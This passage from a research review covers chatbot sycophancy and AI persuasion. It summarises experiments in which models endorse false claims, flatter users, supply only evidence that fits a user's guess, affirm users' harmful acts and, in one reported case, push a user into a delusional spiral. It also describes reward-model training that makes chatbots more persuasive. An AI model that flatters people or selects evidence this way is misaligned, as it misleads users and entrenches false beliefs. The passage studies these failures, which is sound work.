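The newest models have this problem too. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models in 390 conversations in which a simulated user pressed for agreement over five messages. The models failed in 26.2% to 64.4% of them, with GPT-6 Astra near the bottom at 27.4%. Failures included endorsing false claims, undeserved praise and one-sided advice. The researchers had favoured scenarios that another model failed. Instructing the models to put accuracy first reduced GPT-6 Astra's failure rate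 to 3.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. With that instruction, however, most of the models more often ignored or misdescribed what users had said about their feelings. Since changing the instruction reduced failures so much, the models' default behaviour is at least partly the developer's choice.

An older *Scientific Reports* paper found the same weakness in seven models that newer ones have since replaced, according to the University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*. In conversations that repeated false statements, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics, where users would also find mistakes hardest to notice.

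These percentages show that current chatbots have a substantial chance of agreeing with a user who states a mistaken belief, particularly if the user defends it. The percentages measure different things, so they can't be averaged. They also don't show how often people encounter sycophancy in daily use, because the researchers wrote the messages to provoke it.

### Evidence chosen to fit the user's guess

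A chatbot can agree with a user without saying anything false, by offering true examples that fit what the user said. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, models how this affects someone who reasons perfectly by following Bayes' rule, which determines how much each piece of evidence should change a belief. In the model, an honest source draws its examples from the world regardless of what the user thinks, while a sycophantic source picks examples that would be expected if the hypothesis the user just stated were true.

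A small number puzzle shows the difference. Suppose that a hidden rule decides which triples of numbers are allowed, and that the only numbers are the ten even ones from 2 to 20. The user is considering two rules:

- Rule A allows any three even numbers in any order, with repeats, which makes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 triples.
- Rule B allows only even numbers that rise by 2, from 2-4-6 up to 16-18-20, which makes 8 triples.

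The true rule is A, but the user gives each rule a 50% chance. She suggests rule B to a sycophantic chatbot, which replies with a triple that fits, 8-10-12. She assumes the chatbot picked it at random from everything the hidden rule allows. Under rule B, this triple had a 1 in 8 chance of coming up. Under rule A, it had a 1 in 1,000 chance. Her belief in B should therefore become:

(1/8) ÷ (1/8 + 1/1,000) = 99.2%

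After one example, she is almost certain of the wrong rule, even though the triple is an example of the true rule and her arithmetic is correct. A second triple of the same kind would raise her confidence to 99.99%.

An honest source would pick at random from the 1,000 triples that rule A allows. Since 992 of those break rule B, a single example would have a 99.2% chance of showing her that B is wrong.

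She mistakenly assumed that the chatbot had chosen the triple without regard to her guess. If she had known that it would offer a triple fitting rule B whichever rule was true, she would have seen that 8-10-12 was equally likely under both rules, and her belief should have stayed at 50%.

Not every user moves in the wrong direction. Suppose that half of all users suggest rule B and half suggest rule A. Those who suggest B end up 99.2% sure of it. Those who suggest A receive a random triple from A's 1,000, which rules out B 99.2% of the time and makes them 99.2% sure of B the remaining 0.8% of the time. The average belief in B is then:

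0.5 × 99.2% + 0.5 × 0.8% × 99.2% = 50%

The average belief in B is still 50%, although almost every individual has become nearly certain either that B is true or that it is false. With the honest source, the average would have dropped to 0.8%.

The result holds for any set of hypotheses. Let p(h) be the probability that a user gives to hypothesis h before asking. Users state each hypothesis as often as they believe it, so they state h* with probability p(h*), and the chatbot then returns example d with probability p(d | h*). A user who thinks the example came from the world updates by Bayes' rule, where the sum runs over every hypothesis k:

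p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) ÷ Σₖ p(d | k) p(k)

To find the average belief across users, multiply this by how often example d turns up and add the results for all examples. Example d turns up with probability Σ p(d | h*) p(h*), summed over every hypothesis that users might state. This is the same sum as the one under the division sign, so the two cancel:

average belief in h = Σ p(d | h) p(h) = p(h)

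The last step works because the probabilities of all possible examples under h add up to 1. The calculation doesn't include the true state of the world, so on average the conversation can't bring users closer to it. Repeating the exchange doesn't change this, because each round starts from the same average.

The individual's growing confidence comes from adding up the evidence over several examples. After n examples, the user's belief in h* relative to some rival h is:

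log [p(h*) ÷ p(h)] + Σ log [p(dᵢ | h*) ÷ p(dᵢ | h)]

If the examples come from h*, they are on average more probable under h* than under any rival that makes different predictions. The second part therefore tends to grow with every example, and the user becomes surer of h* for as long as she keeps stating it. If the examples come from the world instead, the same reasoning leads her towards whichever hypothesis best matches the world.

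### Testing the model on people

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. They told 557 people that 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. After the first round, GPT-5.1-Chat supplied the sequences, with different instructions for each of five randomly assigned groups. The discovery rates cover the 504 people who gave a final guess.

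| Group | What the chatbot did | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Gave even-number sequences from a fixed random list | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Gave sequences that broke the participant's guess but fitted the rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praised the participant's thinking, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Gave sequences that fitted both the guess and the rule | 8.4% |
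| Default | Ran the game with no instructions about sequences | 5.9% |

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. The researchers had not committed to this comparison before collecting the data, but a difference of nearly 24 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Confidence moved in the opposite direction. It rose by an average of 9.5 points in the confirming group and 5.4 in the default group, and fell by 20.6 in the disconfirming group and 56.8 in the random group. The fall in the random group was mostly justified, since about 70% of that group still had the wrong rule at the end. Among participants who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming examples and fell by 15.8 with disconfirming ones, so the confirming examples made people surer of wrong guesses.

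Other parts of the evidence are weaker. The researchers predicted that the confirming group would find the rule less often than the disconfirming group, but the difference was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that a disconfirming sequence such as 2-8-14 rules out "rising by 2" but still fits "rising even numbers", which is also too narrow. The researchers describe the default chatbot as statistically equivalent to the confirming one, but their test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 points in discovery rates, which is twice the default group's rate. The group that received praise found the rule about as often as the disconfirming group, which suggests that the chatbot's choice of examples matters more than its warm tone.

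Final confidence ratings were missing for 16.1% of the random group but only 1.8% of the confirming group, perhaps because confusing sequences made people give up. This uneven dropout could exaggerate the differences between groups but is unlikely to have created them. If everyone missing from the random group had kept the same confidence throughout, the group's average fall in confidence would still have been about 48 points. If a fifth of the group had left without finding the rule, its discovery rate would still have been about 24%.

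Unlike people arguing about vaccines, participants in this game had no long-held opinions about 2-4-6, didn't risk losing friends by changing their minds, and had no other source of evidence. Batista and Griffiths point out that firm beliefs might be harder to shift, but also that chatbots might agree even more on sensitive subjects because developers train them not to offend. Every confirming example in the game was true and the resulting belief was merely too narrow, whereas a chatbot discussing a public dispute might endorse the opposite of the truth.

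### How a conversation can spiral

In early 2025 an accountant called Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) call cases like his "delusional spiraling", in which long conversations leave someone dangerously confident of an outlandish belief. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. Case reports can't establish that the chatbot's agreement caused the delusions, so the researchers used simulated conversations to test whether it could.

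Their simulated user wonders whether vaccines are safe, and in the simulation they are. She starts out 50% confident that they are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, choosing "safe" or "dangerous" in proportion to how much she believes each. The chatbot then receives two new facts. Because vaccines are safe, each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards safety and a 40% chance of pointing towards danger. A news story about one child's severe allergic reaction, for example, might point towards danger. In an impartial reply, the chatbot passes on one of the two facts at random. In a sycophantic reply, it supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing a fact if necessary.

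The user follows Bayes' rule and assumes every reply is impartial. Each report of danger multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. Once she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety, she is over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, which the researchers count as a catastrophic spiral.

The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each step. With an impartial chatbot, almost no users spiralled. When 10% of replies were sycophantic, significantly more did. When all of them were, half the users became convinced of the falsehood and the other half of the truth, depending on which opinion they happened to voice first. As in Batista and Griffiths's model, users grew certain while their average belief did not move.

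A chatbot that made up facts at random also misled some users. But it misled fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every level, because the facts it made up did not depend on the user's opinions.

#### Why true facts are not enough

Chandra and colleagues next barred the chatbot from inventing facts but still let it choose which of the two facts to pass on. This reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them, and their rate still rose significantly when only 10% of replies were sycophantic.

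In the simulation, an impartial chatbot reports a fact that points towards danger 40% of the time. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a fully sycophantic chatbot can report such a fact whenever at least one of its two facts points that way, which happens 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64% of the time. If she says that they are safe, it reports one only when both facts point towards danger, which happens 16% of the time. Once her belief in danger passes about 71%, she voices it so often that more than half of the facts she hears support it. Her belief then tends to move further from the truth, even though everything she hears is true.

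A user could check every link in a chatbot's answers, find every statement accurate, and still have a misleading sample of the evidence.

#### Why a warning helps only in part

The researchers also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. She estimates this from its replies while also judging whether vaccines are safe. Far fewer users spiralled when they had this warning, and when most of the replies were sycophantic, users noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. But when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, significantly more users spiralled than with an impartial chatbot.

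Even a user who has been warned that chatbots can be agreeable has trouble knowing whether one agrees with her because she is right or because it tends to agree. If it is usually honest, she has good reason to keep listening, but she can't tell which replies to discount. Chandra and colleagues compare her to a judge who knows that the prosecutor picks the evidence but still convicts more often than if an impartial investigator had picked it.

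Combining the warning with a ban on invented facts did not eliminate the spirals either. Warned users were more vulnerable to the chatbot that stuck to true facts than to the one that made things up. The researchers suspect that carefully selected facts leave fewer signs of sycophancy for the user to detect. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed that he had made a mathematical discovery, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were telling them what they wanted to hear, but they continued to spiral.

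The simulation shows that agreement can cause a spiral without any faulty reasoning by the user, but not how often this happens. The researchers chose the settings arbitrarily, and a user who starts out more confident that vaccines are safe is less likely to spiral. The researchers argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, real people should be too. This is plausible for people who take a chatbot's replies at face value, but unlike the simulated user, real people can also lose interest, refuse to change their minds or ask a doctor. The simulated user spends all 100 rounds with a single source and never finds out what the other fact was.

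## What agreeable chatbots do to opinions and confidence

People usually become more confident in their existing opinions after talking to a chatbot that researchers have instructed to agree with them. The changes are much smaller than the spirals in the simulations, and chatbots without such an instruction produce them less consistently. Most of these experiments concern political attitudes or personal quarrels, so they provide better evidence about confidence than about accuracy.

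### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control: one with a chatbot instructed to validate their view, one with a chatbot instructed to question it, and one with a chatbot given no such instructions. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their agreement with gun control, and their certainty, before and after. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

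The agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme, whether for or against the policy. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, quotes an increase of 2.68 percentage points in extremity and 4.04 in certainty. On a 100-point scale, the first figure would move someone from 80 to about 83. This change is small, but it came from one brief conversation.

Press accounts conflict about whether the disagreeable chatbots made people's opinions less extreme. According to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, they made people enjoy the conversation less but didn't reduce extremity. But Rathje and colleagues state in their abstract that these chatbots reduced both extremity and certainty, and Iyer reports that extremity fell by 2.28 points compared with the control group.

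The researchers expected GPT-4o to make attitudes more extreme even without instructions, but they found no statistically significant increase. The main result therefore describes what a deliberately agreeable chatbot can do, though GPT-4o may still have a small effect without instructions.

Agreeable chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, but this finding is less secure. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues looked for the same effect in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a study in which people talked to chatbots about personal matters for three weeks. Self-ratings relative to the average person were only 0.06 standard deviations higher with an agreeable chatbot than with a neutral one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

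#### One-sided facts and validation

An agreeable chatbot usually tells users that their view is sound and gives them facts that support it. Rathje and colleagues separated these two behaviors in their third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini). Some of the agreeable chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated. A validating chatbot might tell a supporter of gun control that her concern is reasonable, whereas one that supplies facts might cite death rates in countries with stricter laws. The researchers divided the disagreeable chatbots in the same way.

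Iyer reports that people who talked to an agreeable chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to a disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation, while the evidence the chatbot selected apparently changed their attitudes. This fits the Bayesian account, in which true but selected examples are enough to mislead a careful reasoner.

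The comparison is between agreeable and disagreeable chatbots, so part of the gap may come from opposing facts that moderated people's views, as the first experiment would suggest.

These experiments do not show whether participants became more or less accurate. Opinions on abortion or immigration depend partly on values, and the researchers did not check whether participants' factual beliefs were correct.

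### Conviction in personal disputes

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues studied chatbots' agreement with users about the users' own behaviour. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed something a user had done or planned to do.

| Messages sent to the models | People's endorsement rate | Models' average rate |
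|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful, deceitful or illegal acts | not compared | 47% |

News reports mostly quoted one figure from this part of the study, that the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. The researchers' university attributes the figure to the first two sets of messages (Stanford, 2026). It must be a gap in percentage points, because the researchers chose Reddit posts that the community had condemned, which makes the human rate for those posts zero, and no rate can be 49% higher than zero. The Decoder reports that on requests for advice, individual models were 38 to 55 percentage points above the human rate.

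The rates also exclude replies that gave no clear verdict. The median model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the advice requests (29%) and 1,432 of the harmful statements (22%). The models therefore explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of all the harmful statements, which is still a lot for messages about forging a signature or lying to a colleague.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the poster in a quarrel where Reddit users had sided against the poster but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. They read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an agreeable or a disapproving chatbot. Afterward, everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends. The table gives the difference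 in ratings between the agreeable and disapproving groups.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller in the live conversations, perhaps because people could compare the chatbot's reply with their own memories of the conflict. Still, a full point on a seven-point scale is a substantial change in conviction. Participants also wrote messages to the other person, and half of those in the agreeable condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% in the disapproving condition.

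The disapproving chatbot caused an unknown part of these differences. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues compared agreeable and neutral chatbots in an additional study of 1,099 people discussing conflicts. After one conversation, people who used the agreeable chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. The two studies don't contradict each other, because these outcomes differ from feeling in the right. But an agreeable chatbot may do less harm relative to a neutral one than Cheng and colleagues' figures suggest.

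A quarrel differs from a contested factual claim because the chatbot hears only one person's account and cannot find out what the flatmate or sister actually said. If someone repeats a false claim about vaccines, both the chatbot and the user can check it. Reddit users decided who was "wrong" in the quarrels, and they may have judged by norms that the participants did not share.

Agreement may nevertheless work in a similar way in personal quarrels and factual disputes. The agreeable replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, just as an agreeable chatbot discussing gun control left out facts on the other side. The experiments make it plausible that users will become surer of a mistaken factual claim when a chatbot endorses it. They can't show how much surer, because people's pride and relationships were at stake in the quarrels.

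### Why users may not notice

People in Rathje and colleagues' experiments viewed the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the agreeable chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", although it was repeating their own side of the story. A user has to know what an answer leaves out to recognise that it is one-sided, and someone who asks about an unfamiliar claim usually doesn't. Users also see facts as plain information when they fit an existing opinion and as an argument when they don't.

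General wariness of AI did little to protect people from the effect of agreeable replies. In the experiment that labelled identical replies as coming from an AI or a person, participants trusted the supposed AI less and rated its advice as worse. But agreeable replies increased their sense of being right equally under both labels. A machine-like tone did not change this effect. Participants who saw the adviser as objective were the most affected.

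People also tend to prefer the chatbot that agrees with them. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return to the agreeable chatbot in the conflict and warm-or-machine-like experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabeled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, and asked which they would most like to keep talking to. The agreeable one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice, so some users evidently notice the difference and care about it.

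This preference has a limit. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, people found a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when it had an added instruction to support their leanings. They also seemed less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this was weaker. Most decisions in the study affected participants' pay, which may have made them value information more than reassurance. Default chatbots may already be about as agreeable as people want when trying to get something right.

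### The case for a milder verdict

Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or the evidence is mixed, so a rise in certainty may be an improvement. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports a broader argument by the Financial Times' data editor that chatbots tend to move users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgment. If so, a somewhat agreeable chatbot could still improve the beliefs of people who would otherwise have used a worse source.

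Friendliness may also make a correction easier to accept. LaMontagne reports in *AI Sycophancy* that researchers led by Sinan Aral at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy are testing this idea. They distinguish numerical sycophancy, where the model shifts its answer towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, where it flatters and reassures the user. If a user guesses that a programme costs $2 billion when it costs $5 billion, a numerically sycophantic chatbot might answer $3 billion, while a verbally sycophantic one might call the guess sensible and then give the correct figure.

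The MIT team plans to measure both kinds of sycophancy in leading models. It will also vary both kinds in the chatbot's answers, observe how far people's opinions shift at different levels, and then assess the quality of their decisions. Participants will be asked how confident they were at the start and how much of the sycophancy they recognised. The experiment was still in progress when LaMontagne described it, so the benefits of well-judged flattery remain a hypothesis.

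Conlon and Schwardmann provide the strongest evidence so far that a sycophantic chatbot can do more good than harm. They recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, forecasting a company's earnings or dividing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes. The user's first message to the chatbot normally included that leaning.

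| | Default chatbot | Chatbot told to support the user's leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's points that favoured the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between people with opposite leanings, compared with no chat | −0.22 standard deviations | −0.03 standard deviations (not significant) |

The default chatbot favoured the user's side but still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chat, their choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations, and the conversation closed about a fifth of that gap. It also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people had usually already thought of the reasons for their leaning, so the chatbot's opposing points were more likely to be new to them. Of the 249 experts they surveyed, 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

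However, instructing the chatbot to be sycophantic removed nearly all of the narrowing. The sycophantic chatbot also increased people's certainty more than the default one did and reduced their errors less, although the difference in errors was not significant in every analysis. Across tasks, the share of supporting points best predicted how far apart people ended up, followed by agreement and then flattery. This agrees with Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, although Conlon and Schwardmann did not randomise those features separately.

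Two things limit how far the finding extends to disputed claims. Part of the narrowing came from three either-or decisions, where people already at one end of the scale could move only towards the other. When the researchers used people's certainty instead of their choice for those tasks, the overall effect fell to 0.13 standard deviations. More importantly, a tax calculation rarely involves someone's political identity or years of online reading, as a disputed claim can. The result probably applies better to someone hearing a claim for the first time than to someone who has defended it for years.

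It is also unclear how agreeable a chatbot should be in such experiments to be realistic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found that their default chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average. They saw no clear trend over time. The comparison supports the objection that studies with specially instructed chatbots exaggerate the danger. But Cheng and colleagues matched the agreeable chatbot in their live conversations to the endorsement rates of commercial systems, and it still left people more convinced than a disapproving one did. Ordinary chatbots may be more agreeable about quarrels than about tax bills, because a user's account of a quarrel gives them less to disagree with.

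### Repeated and everyday use

The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to testing whether the effect of agreement builds up over time. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal topic with it every other day. People with the agreeable chatbot felt more certain of their perspectives than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more than those with the neutral one. Their certainty stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks, rather than growing as it would in a spiral.

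The trial could not easily have produced a spiral, though, because the software erased the history after each conversation and participants chose from a list of 16 personal topics. The simulated users, by contrast, returned to a single claim for 100 rounds. Commercial chatbots can store details about their users, which can make the chatbots more agreeable in long conversations, according to Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*.

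Friends and relatives can correct a mistaken belief that a chatbot has endorsed, but only if the user still talks to them about it. After three weeks, people usually still preferred to take personal advice from those close to them, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the agreeable chatbot than with the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to an agreeable chatbot were more likely to feel they had already discussed the matter enough.

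*AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT and Grok that used simulated users with political leanings, found that the chatbots adopted users' framing. Researchers can look for the same pattern outside experiments in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. These transcripts could show how often chatbots endorse false claims, but not how often they strengthen false beliefs, because a transcript doesn't reveal what someone believed beforehand or whether they believed the reply.

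Any such rate also depends heavily on which conversations are counted. If a chatbot endorsed a false political claim in one of every 1,000 conversations, that would be about one in every 39 political conversations, because only 3.9% of the conversations in Zu's collections were political. A low rate can also affect many people. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so a harm that reached one user in 10,000 each week would reach 90,000 people. The rates of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 are hypothetical, but they show why researchers can see both a low risk per chat and a large total harm, as Particle.news reports.

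### Changes that reduce agreement

Cheng and colleagues found that neither a less human tone nor an AI label weakened the agreeable reply's influence. Removing the user's opinion from the question looks more promising. O'Brien (2026), in *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’*, describes a working paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, which found that a chatbot is less likely to be sycophantic if it first turns the user's statement into a question. For example, "I'm sure sweeteners cause heart disease" would become "Do sweeteners cause heart disease?" Users can do this themselves, much as Batista advised voters to leave their preferences out of their prompts.

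Developers can also instruct a model to put accuracy first, which sharply reduced failures in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests. But the results for that instruction, like those for rewording, cover only the chatbot's replies, so they don't show how much less a user would come to believe a false claim.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment compared a chatbot instructed to support the user's leaning with the same chatbot without that instruction. Without it, the chatbot raised more opposing points, and participants with opposite leanings moved closer together. They also enjoyed the conversation more. Making a chatbot less sycophantic therefore does not necessarily make it less popular, at least if it starts out more sycophantic than ordinary products.

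Making a chatbot challenge everything would weaken true beliefs along with false ones, and people would probably dismiss it as biased. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment suggests keeping the friendly tone but changing which facts the chatbot presents. A supporter of gun control, for example, would hear the strongest evidence on both sides from a chatbot she still enjoys talking to. The researchers did not test that combination.

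Some companies now let users choose a chatbot's personality, and the MIT researchers hope to match its sycophancy to the person. A setting that changes only the warmth of replies might do little harm, but if it also changes which facts the chatbot mentions, the people most attached to a mistaken belief could choose the version least likely to correct it.

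## How chatbots persuade: many facts, fitted to the person's reasons

An agreeable chatbot strengthens opinions its users already hold. Chatbots can also argue people out of their opinions, and in the largest experiments they do so mainly by supplying a lot of facts. Giving chatbots personal data about the user makes them only slightly more persuasive, although many researchers and journalists had worried about it.

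### Two kinds of tailoring

"Tailoring" can mean using personal data, such as someone's age or political party, to guess which argument will appeal to them, or it can mean answering the reasons they have just given. Suppose a retired woman opposes a congestion charge because the only bus to the hospital runs once an hour. A chatbot working from her age might talk about how air pollution affects older people's lungs, while one answering her reason would tell her how much of the revenue goes to buses.

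Personal data helps a chatbot persuade only if different kinds of people respond to different arguments, and the gain is large only if their responses differ a lot. Suppose one argument moves younger people by 10 points and older people by 9, while another does the reverse. In an audience split evenly by age, using the same argument for everyone would move opinion by 9.5 points on average, and perfect targeting would move it by 10. If the less suitable argument moved people by only 2 points, targeting would raise the average from 6 to 10.

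A chatbot needs no prior data about a person to answer their reasons for a belief. The person has to state those reasons, and the chatbot needs relevant facts for whatever they raise. A language model can produce such facts within seconds on most subjects, whereas a human persuader has to have read about the subject beforehand.

### Measuring persuasion in points

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) compares personal data with other things that might make a chatbot persuasive. Its three experiments covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. They involved 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations.

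The participants, all UK adults, rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 on three questions and explained their view in writing. They then talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them of that position. They could stop after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards they rated the position again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. It measures support for policies rather than accuracy, and it averaged 9.4 points across all versions of the chatbot.

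Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message from the same model instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's message moved readers by 6.1 points, and its conversations moved people by 2.9 points more than the message did. A month later, the conversation's effect had fallen to 3.2 points and the message's to 3.0, so almost none of the advantage remained.

### Why personal data added little

The researchers personalized the chatbots in three ways. They put each participant's first rating and written explanation in the chatbot's instructions, trained models on conversations paired with nine personal details such as age and political party, and used the same details to choose between possible replies. On average, personal data added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. The researchers note that even a small gain can matter when a campaign reaches millions of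 people.

This comparison provides little evidence about the effect of answering people's reasons, because participants also raised objections with the chatbots that had no personal data, and those chatbots could reply. One of the three methods only told the chatbot in advance what it could have learnt by asking. The result therefore shows that extra information about a person makes a chatbot little more persuasive when it is already talking to them.

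The evidence that answering people's reasons persuades them is less direct. Conversations persuaded people more than fixed messages did immediately afterward, which fits the idea, but conversations also had room for more facts. Asking people about their views doesn't seem to be enough. Chatbots told to explore the participant's views thoroughly before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing, persuaded less than chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible, perhaps because the questions used up turns that could have gone to facts. Experiments on conspiracy beliefs, where the chatbot starts from the person's own reasons, show that the approach can work. To isolate the effect of answering those reasons, researchers would have to compare two chatbots that give the same number of facts, with only one responding to what the person said.

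### Gains from training and prompting

Training chatbots to persuade worked better than giving them participants' personal data. The most successful method used a reward model, a second program that scores possible replies. The researchers trained it on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a person's opinion would move. Each time a participant sent a message, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

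| Change to the chatbot | Effect before the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Reward model, with openly available models | 7.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (projected) | 10.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 9.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Personal data | 8.5 points | 0.4 points |

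According to the published summary, further training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. That figure probably comes from Llama3.1-8B, a small, freely available model. The reward model raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. An organisation therefore doesn't need the biggest model to be persuasive. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations, by contrast, brought no detectable gain.

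A company's ordinary updates can affect a model's persuasiveness even more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. OpenAI had changed the model's further training, but outsiders can't see how.

The researchers also randomly assigned each chatbot one of eight instructions. The plainest was only to be as persuasive as it could, and others were to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or show that other people agreed. The instruction to provide facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction, or 27% more. Appeals to moral values did worse than the plain instruction, but people may find such appeals more convincing from a person than from a chatbot.

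### Information density

The factual instruction suggested a simpler explanation for many of the differences: the most persuasive chatbots made the most checkable claims. The researchers call the number of such claims in a conversation its information density. "The charge cut traffic by a fifth" counts as a claim, but "traffic jams are miserable" does not. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts for a sample of 198 messages correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

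The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The reward model also increased the number of claims, with the largest increases in the models whose persuasiveness it improved most.

Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between all the versions of the chatbot, and 75% among only the models whose further training was done by their developers. These percentages concern differences between the versions' average effects, so they don't explain why one participant changed their mind and another didn't.

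They also don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because the researchers randomised the instruction rather than the number of claims. A stronger test would limit how much a chatbot can say without changing its strategy.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran that test as part of a comparison between AI models and skilled humans. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated one of ten UK policy positions, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI model that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The researchers instructed the persuading models, which included Claude Opus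 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to argue with information.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten positions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

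| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
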